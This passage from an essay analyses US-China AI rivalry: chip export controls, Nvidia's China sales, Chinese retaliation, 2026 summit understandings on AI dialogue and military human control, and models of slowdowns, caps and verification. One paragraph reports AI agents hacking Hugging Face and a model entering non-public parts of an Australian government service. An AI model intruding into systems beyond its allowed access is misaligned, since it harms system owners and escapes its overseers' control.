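Lost sales overstate the cost to the United States, though. If other customers would buy every chip Nvidia can make, blocking a sale to China costs the country very little. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Only $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of it, came from licensed data centre chips sold to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H20 charge was more of a real loss, because Nvidia had designed that chip for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere.

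A government that blocks a sale must have a weight ψ above the ratio of the American gain to the Chinese gain. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75 percent, the $2.4 billion of sales earned it roughly $1.8 billion. Suppose the Chinese buyers valued the chips at $3.6 billion and so gained $1.2 billion after paying for them. The ratio is then 1.5, and no ψ of 1 or less would justify blocking the sale. An official who wants to block it must think the chips are worth much more to China as a state than to the companies buying them, most plausibly because they add to China's power.

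China's retaliation added to the harm that the export controls did to the United States. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the American memory company Micron's products, and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, Beijing banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

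Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these elements, and within weeks Ford had to stop work at a Chicago car plant because it lacked rare-earth magnets. China announced much broader controls that October, shortly after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The two governments could now bargain over American chip policy.

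### Why Washington started selling again

The Trump administration reversed its H20 decision in July 2025, three months after making it. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the chips would have to enter the United States for testing, so the government could charge a 25 percent import tariff.

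Money for the Treasury doesn't explain much of this. A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion is $600 million a quarter, which is tiny next to federal revenue of more than $5 trillion a year. The charge also does little to make the deal more equal. If Nvidia pays it out of profit, the money only moves within the United States. The deal becomes more equal only if Chinese buyers pay more for the same chips.

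Bargaining and lobbying explain more of US policy on chip exports than the aim of keeping a lead does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip in the 2025 trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to allow sales to a deal on rare earth magnets. Reuters reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In April 2026, he argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

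But supporters of the sales also said the sales would help the United States stay ahead. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that keeping American chips out of China would hand a huge market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology, but not the best ones. Opponents replied that China's laboratories were short of computing power and that the sales would help them catch up. Much of this disagreement was about which policy would preserve the American lead, so the decision to sell doesn't show that the government had stopped caring about that lead.

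The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets conditions on chip exports to China that are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and exports must not delay American orders. Buyers must also screen out unauthorised users, and the bureau still forbids military uses.

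The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has since been followed by two more, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. American policy has therefore returned to roughly the lead of "a couple of generations" that Sullivan had rejected as too small. The rule's performance limit is fixed, however, so the permitted chips will fall further behind unless the government raises the limit.

### China turns the chips away

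Beijing didn't welcome the offer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported that some officials had found Lutnick's remark insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ended October 2025.

The H200 did a little better. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, in August 2026. American licences allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

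China was refusing chips that its own companies wanted, which seems a clearer sacrifice than the American controls. AsiaOne attributes the refusal to reluctance to rely more on American technology. Powell's model can explain this without assuming that China dislikes gaps between itself and its rival. If Chinese companies built their models around Nvidia's chips, Washington could later demand concessions by threatening to cut off the supply. China would be giving up computing power now to avoid being vulnerable to that threat. However, China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and a government protecting Huawei from competition would refuse the chips too.

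### The rules at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but she didn't say why. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast. The halt could reflect Chinese import limits, political pressure in Washington or both, so it isn't good evidence of a new American policy.

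The day before, the Commerce Department had released a rule on remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries without importing any. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200s. Centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Malaysia and Singapore, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

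The government had already tried to close part of this gap. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies based in China need licences for advanced chips wherever their data centres are. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* traces this requirement to 2023, so the guidance mostly restated a rule that companies had begun to doubt.

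Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but soon returned. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but said the company had followed the rules. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declines to appear on 17 December.

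Both parties at the Senate Banking Committee hearing wanted stricter controls, but for different reasons. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, focused on the US lead, saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner and that the United States must preserve its dominance. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected to a particular use of the technology, saying that no American she had met wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

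### The gap, military use or money?

These motives lead to different predictions about what the government will restrict and when it will give way.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the gap | Limits on all Chinese buyers, even when sales are profitable | Sullivan's speech, the China-wide rules, limits on remote access | H20 and H200 sales, unless they slow Huawei |
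| Denying military uses | Civilian sales allowed where the government can check who uses the chips | The reasons given in 2022, user screening in 2026 | The best chips stay off limits even to civilian buyers |
| Commercial and bargaining motives | Looser limits when lost sales grow or China has something to trade | The 2025 reversals, Nvidia's lobbying, the link to rare earths | The best chips stay off limits although they would earn the most |

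Commercial and bargaining motives best explain the timing of the reversals. Washington loosened the controls when Nvidia's potential losses were largest and China had shown that it could stop American factories. But these motives don't explain why Washington refused to sell Blackwell chips, which would have brought in more money and been worth more in a trade deal. Washington seems to have withheld some chips altogether because it was concerned about China's power, and to have decided what to do with the rest on commercial and diplomatic grounds.

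Fear of the gap is harder to separate from fear of military use. The American government approved H200 sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but restricts its access to better chips. If officials cared only about the Chinese army, they could in principle let such companies buy the best chips and inspect how they used them. But a general-purpose model may also be a capable tool for cyberattacks, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. An official who wanted only to deny China new weapons might therefore restrict every large Chinese developer, just as an official worried about the overall gap would.

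### Did the controls tighten as AI became more valuable?

Chip export controls showed a state paying to keep its lead until the spring of 2025, but not consistently after that. Nvidia's revenue, a rough measure of how much buyers value AI computing, rose from $5.9 billion in the quarter ended October 2022 to $57 billion three years later and $115.8 billion a year after that. The controls mostly tightened during the first increase, but during the second the government approved sales of a much more powerful chip than the one it had restricted in April 2025. The most sweeping change, in October 2022, came several weeks before the release of ChatGPT set off general excitement about AI.

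It is unclear whether the tightening of November 2026 restored the earlier trend. It came four months after Kimi K3 upset American estimates of China's lag, but also days after Huang's resignation, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, so the pressure to act came at least partly from outside the department. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi. He might have wanted something to bargain with, or the rule might simply have been ready.

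Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding since 2022 "in fits and starts", which is fair for the period as a whole. But Washington approved H200 sales to China, so either ψ did not rise in step with AI's value, or the harm from refusing, through lost sales and Chinese retaliation, grew faster than the fear of what China would do with the chips.

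## What restraint have the United States and China accepted, and what have they refused?

Washington and Beijing fought over chips but agreed on a few limits and procedures for AI itself. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in such decisions. China had not made the commitment publicly before, but there was little sign that it planned to automate a launch. Officials from the two countries had also held their first government talks on AI in Geneva that May but issued no joint statement.

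### The meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists agreements on aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments did discuss an official AI dialogue, but they did not formally set one up.

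By then China had a new reason to want one. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traces some of the interest in AI safety to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber capabilities. Chinese officials first suspected the model was hype or a pretext for restricting their access. Later they worried that American companies could build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Being behind therefore gave Beijing a reason to want limits on how countries use AI, but also a reason to reject limits on catching up.

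Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China denied the accusation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI session took place within the trade talks, so the negotiators who discussed AI were also bargaining over tariffs.

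Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold another exchange in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

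By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

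Bessent wanted the next talks to go further. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list this topic.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

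The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should always keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima statement, which covered one specific decision and which both governments announced.

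It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their talks there as that exchange. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for that month.

### Which of these would change the gap?

Neither government seems to have formally proposed that both countries slow frontier AI development. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. "Refused" in the table therefore means that both governments rejected the idea in public, not that they negotiated and failed to agree.

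| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the AI gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Both governments announced it in 2024 | None |
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | None |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026, no published rules | Very small |
| Humans in major military decisions | Announced by the United States in November 2026 | Small, unless one military relies more on automation |
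| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by the United States, no known result | Small, probably in China's favor |
| An end to Chinese distillation | Demanded by the United States; China denies the practice | Would help preserve the American lead |
| Slower frontier development | Refused | Could preserve, close or reverse the lead |

Both governments have accepted only restraints that leave the gap between them almost unchanged, as one would expect if they cared about that gap. Bessent likewise said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. But he also had to defend it at home, where critics might have asked what the United States had conceded.

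The incident channel is likely to reveal more about the frontrunner's models than the laggard's. Most of the serious public incidents have involved American models. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If the frontrunner has more incidents because its models can do more, it will send more alerts, and the laggard will learn something about those models' abilities from each one. The effect is probably slight, since the victims of such incidents often find out anyway.

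Chip sales fit the pattern less well. Washington approved H200 sales to China that could have narrowed the gap, and Beijing held most of them back. But either government could reverse these trade decisions, whereas restraint would limit what each could build for itself.

### Or are they just cheap?

The list has a simpler explanation than relative gains. Talking is easy, and so is promising to keep humans in charge of decisions that no general wants to hand over anyway. Inspectors could not easily check such a promise, because satellite images don't show whether an officer has to approve the strikes that software recommends. A government that ignored relative gains completely could have signed everything on the list and refused a slowdown because it wanted the economic benefits of AI.

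To separate the two explanations, one would need proposals that are costly but leave the gap alone, or cheap but change it.

| | Leaves the gap alone | Changes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Nuclear statement, dialogue, incident channel: accepted | American help in protecting Chinese networks: not agreed |
| **Costly** | Compulsory tests before any frontier release: not yet tried | Slower frontier development: refused |

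Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, suggests that Washington at least consider giving China some protection through defensive uses of models like Mythos. This would cost the United States little money but would reduce its advantage in cyberattack. If Washington refused, that would be some evidence that it cares more about its lead over China than about the cost. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that finds flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers, and officials might fear misuse more than the loss of a lead.

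Compulsory testing would be a better experiment. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Suppose an American company would release a model in January and a Chinese company would match it in May. If both had to spend two months on tests, the releases would move to March and July. Both companies would lose time and sales, but the lag would still be four months. If the two governments accepted a strict testing rule and let outsiders check compliance, it would no longer be possible to say that they accept only restraints that require them to give up little. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since the tests could reveal secrets.

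Domestic politics may also explain the refusal to slow down. According to Mills, Trump cited the Department of Justice as the main guardrail on AI. A president who opposes new AI rules at home has little reason to accept them in a treaty, whatever China does. But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a concern about the gap with China.

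### Slowing down from ahead and from behind

Agreements to slow down can either widen or narrow the gap. Suppose American AI is at 100 on some scale of capability, Chinese AI is at 85, and each gains 2.5 points a month, so that China is six months behind. The table shows where each would be after a year.

| Agreement | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 115 | 15 |
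| Both freeze | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Both go at half speed | 115 | 100 | 15 |
| Neither may pass 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Only the United States stops | 100 | 115 | −15 |

A cap binds the United States after four months but doesn't bind China until month ten, and by then the American lead is gone. An American negotiator would therefore prefer a freeze and a Chinese negotiator would prefer a cap, even if both thought the two policies were equally safe.

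An agreement to move at half speed would keep the lead at 15 points but double China's lag from six months to 12. The two governments could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether half speed was fair.

China objects that a slowdown would keep the United States ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset, its wish to widen its lead, as the main problem in the competition over AI. American calls for restraint can easily reinforce this suspicion. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a slowdown that satisfied Amodei would ever let China catch up.

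The American objection is that a slowdown would hand China the lead, or at least give up an advantage the United States could have kept. This makes sense if only American companies would actually slow down, or if the slowdown were a cap that China had not yet reached.

If both governments cared only about the gap and had the same agreement in mind, these objections could not both be right. Any narrowing of the US lead helps China as much as it hurts the United States, so one of the two should want the deal. When both refuse, they must have different agreements in mind, expect different outcomes without one, or object for reasons unrelated to the gap.

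The United States and China could easily have different expectations about how the gap between them will change. AISI's tests of open-weight models suggest that China's lag has been shrinking. If so, a freeze would preserve a lead that the United States is about to lose, and an American government that believed this and cared only about the gap should ask for one. It might refuse because it expects AI to speed up American AI research and widen the lead again, while Beijing might refuse because it expects to keep catching up.

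Optimism on both sides can be expensive. Suppose each government expects to gain 10 points on the other if there is no freeze, and a freeze would make each safer by an amount S, measured in the same points. By its own estimate, each gives up 10 and receives S, while its rival receives S and gives up nothing. With a relative-gains weight of ψ, it accepts only if

S − 10 − ψS > 0, which means S > 10/(1 − ψ).

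The safety benefit has to exceed 10 if ψ is 0, 20 if ψ is 0.5 and 50 if ψ is 0.8. If a government doesn't see its rival's safety as a threat, which is the more natural reading of Powell, 10 is enough whatever the value of ψ. Better forecasts might help more than a change of attitude, because the two governments can't each gain 10 points relative to the other.

The fear of cheating is also unequal. If the United States froze and China secretly continued, China would take six months to catch up, so American inspectors would have that long to discover the violation before the United States fell behind. They would have only three months if that is China's real lag. China would have no such grace period, because it starts behind and any American cheating would widen the gap at once. The United States could therefore tolerate slower inspections than China could, although it also risks losing its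 lead.

Either side could offer concessions, the frontrunner to get the laggard to accept a freeze or the laggard to get the frontrunner to accept a cap. Advanced chips would be an awkward concession, since they would help China build the AI that the agreement was meant to limit. Tariff cuts would be easier to offer. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the earlier summits of 2026 produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, the same officials could link the two subjects, but a dispute over soybeans might then interrupt an agreement on AI.

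None of this makes a slowdown likely soon. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) says the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) also describes a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

### Could a ratio work?

A ratio would let both countries keep developing AI while fixing the gap between them. The naval powers agreed to such a ratio for battleships in 1922. For AI, computing power is the obvious thing to count.

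The two governments would first have to agree on the present ratio. If the computing power behind frontier models grows tenfold a year, a Chinese lag of three months would mean that the United States is using about 1.8 times as much as China for its best models, and a lag of eight months would mean about 4.6 times as much. Both lags are within the range of estimates published in 2026. A compromise of 3 to 1 would allow China 33 percent of the American total. A Chinese government that believed the shorter estimate would see this as a cut from 56 percent, while an American government that believed the longer one would see it as a rise from 22 percent.

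Even a ratio that both sides accepted might not stay fair. If Chinese developers found a way to train equally good models with half the computing power and kept it secret, a 3 to 1 ratio in chips would in effect become 1.5 to 1. Distillation would have a similar result. The United States might then demand a new ratio, but China would have good reason to refuse, because it had kept to the one it signed.

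Inspectors would also have to find the chips, which are much easier to hide than battleships were. They would need access to data centres in both countries and a way to count the computing power that companies rent abroad, and even an honest declaration would omit smuggled chips. And as Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaty showed, a country may accept a lower limit than its rival's for years and later demand equality.

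### Limits on dangerous uses

Limits on particular uses look more promising because they don't require anyone to measure the whole gap between the two countries. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The best candidates are uses by third parties that both governments fear, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with the help of AI. Neither country would lose much power by preventing this, and an epidemic could reach both.

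The choice of rule could still favor one side. A ban on publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological skills would mainly restrict Chinese companies, because they make most of the leading open-weight models. A rule against releasing the most capable closed models to the public would mainly restrict American companies. Both rules would address the same danger, but each government would probably prefer the one that restricted the other's companies.

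Military limits also depend on how their terms are defined. The Shenzhen understanding covers "major" actions, but nobody has said which actions are major or what a human must do to be involved. Suppose a fleet faces 2,000 incoming missiles and drones, and an officer takes five seconds to approve each interception. The approvals would take almost three hours, longer than the attack would last. The officer could instead approve the whole defense once and let software choose the targets, but the two governments might disagree about whether that counts as human control. If both insisted on approval for every shot, the military that relied more on automated defense would give up more.

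A limit on use also holds only if each side can notice a violation and identify who was responsible. This is hard for cyberattacks, where AI is already most useful, and harder for decisions inside a command centre, which leave no evidence outside it. Such limits may therefore work best where each government would want to obey them even if its rival cheated. Human control of nuclear weapons probably meets that condition, because a leader who lets software decide whether to launch risks starting a war by accident.

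### Joint research that reveals little

The United States and China could also cooperate on AI safety without limiting AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They conclude that the risks vary by subject and that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

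Verification researchers look for ways to check a claim about an AI system without seeing the system, for example by proving that a data centre has not done a training run above an agreed size. Both countries would need to trust the method, which is a reason to develop it together. Knowing how it works should not help either country build a stronger model. The incident channel badly needs a protocol, or agreed procedure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis.

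Exchanging tests, as Bessent proposed, is riskier. A good test of whether a model can break into a browser also gives the other side's developers a target to train towards, and it may reveal how capable the sender's own models are. The countries could share only general methods and keep the hardest test questions secret. Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

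Researchers may learn less from each other the more carefully they avoid sensitive subjects. Companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge, and Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system doesn't include them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that such a system would change little about the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

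Success could weaken the case for restraint, since a state in Roussel and colleagues' model is less willing to pause when it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Both countries would be safer at any given speed but would have more reason to race. Verification research is less likely to have this effect because it makes cheating easier to detect without making a race safer. If China is three months behind, an inspection method that exposes a secret training run in two months would give the United States time to respond before it lost its lead, but one that takes a year would be too late.
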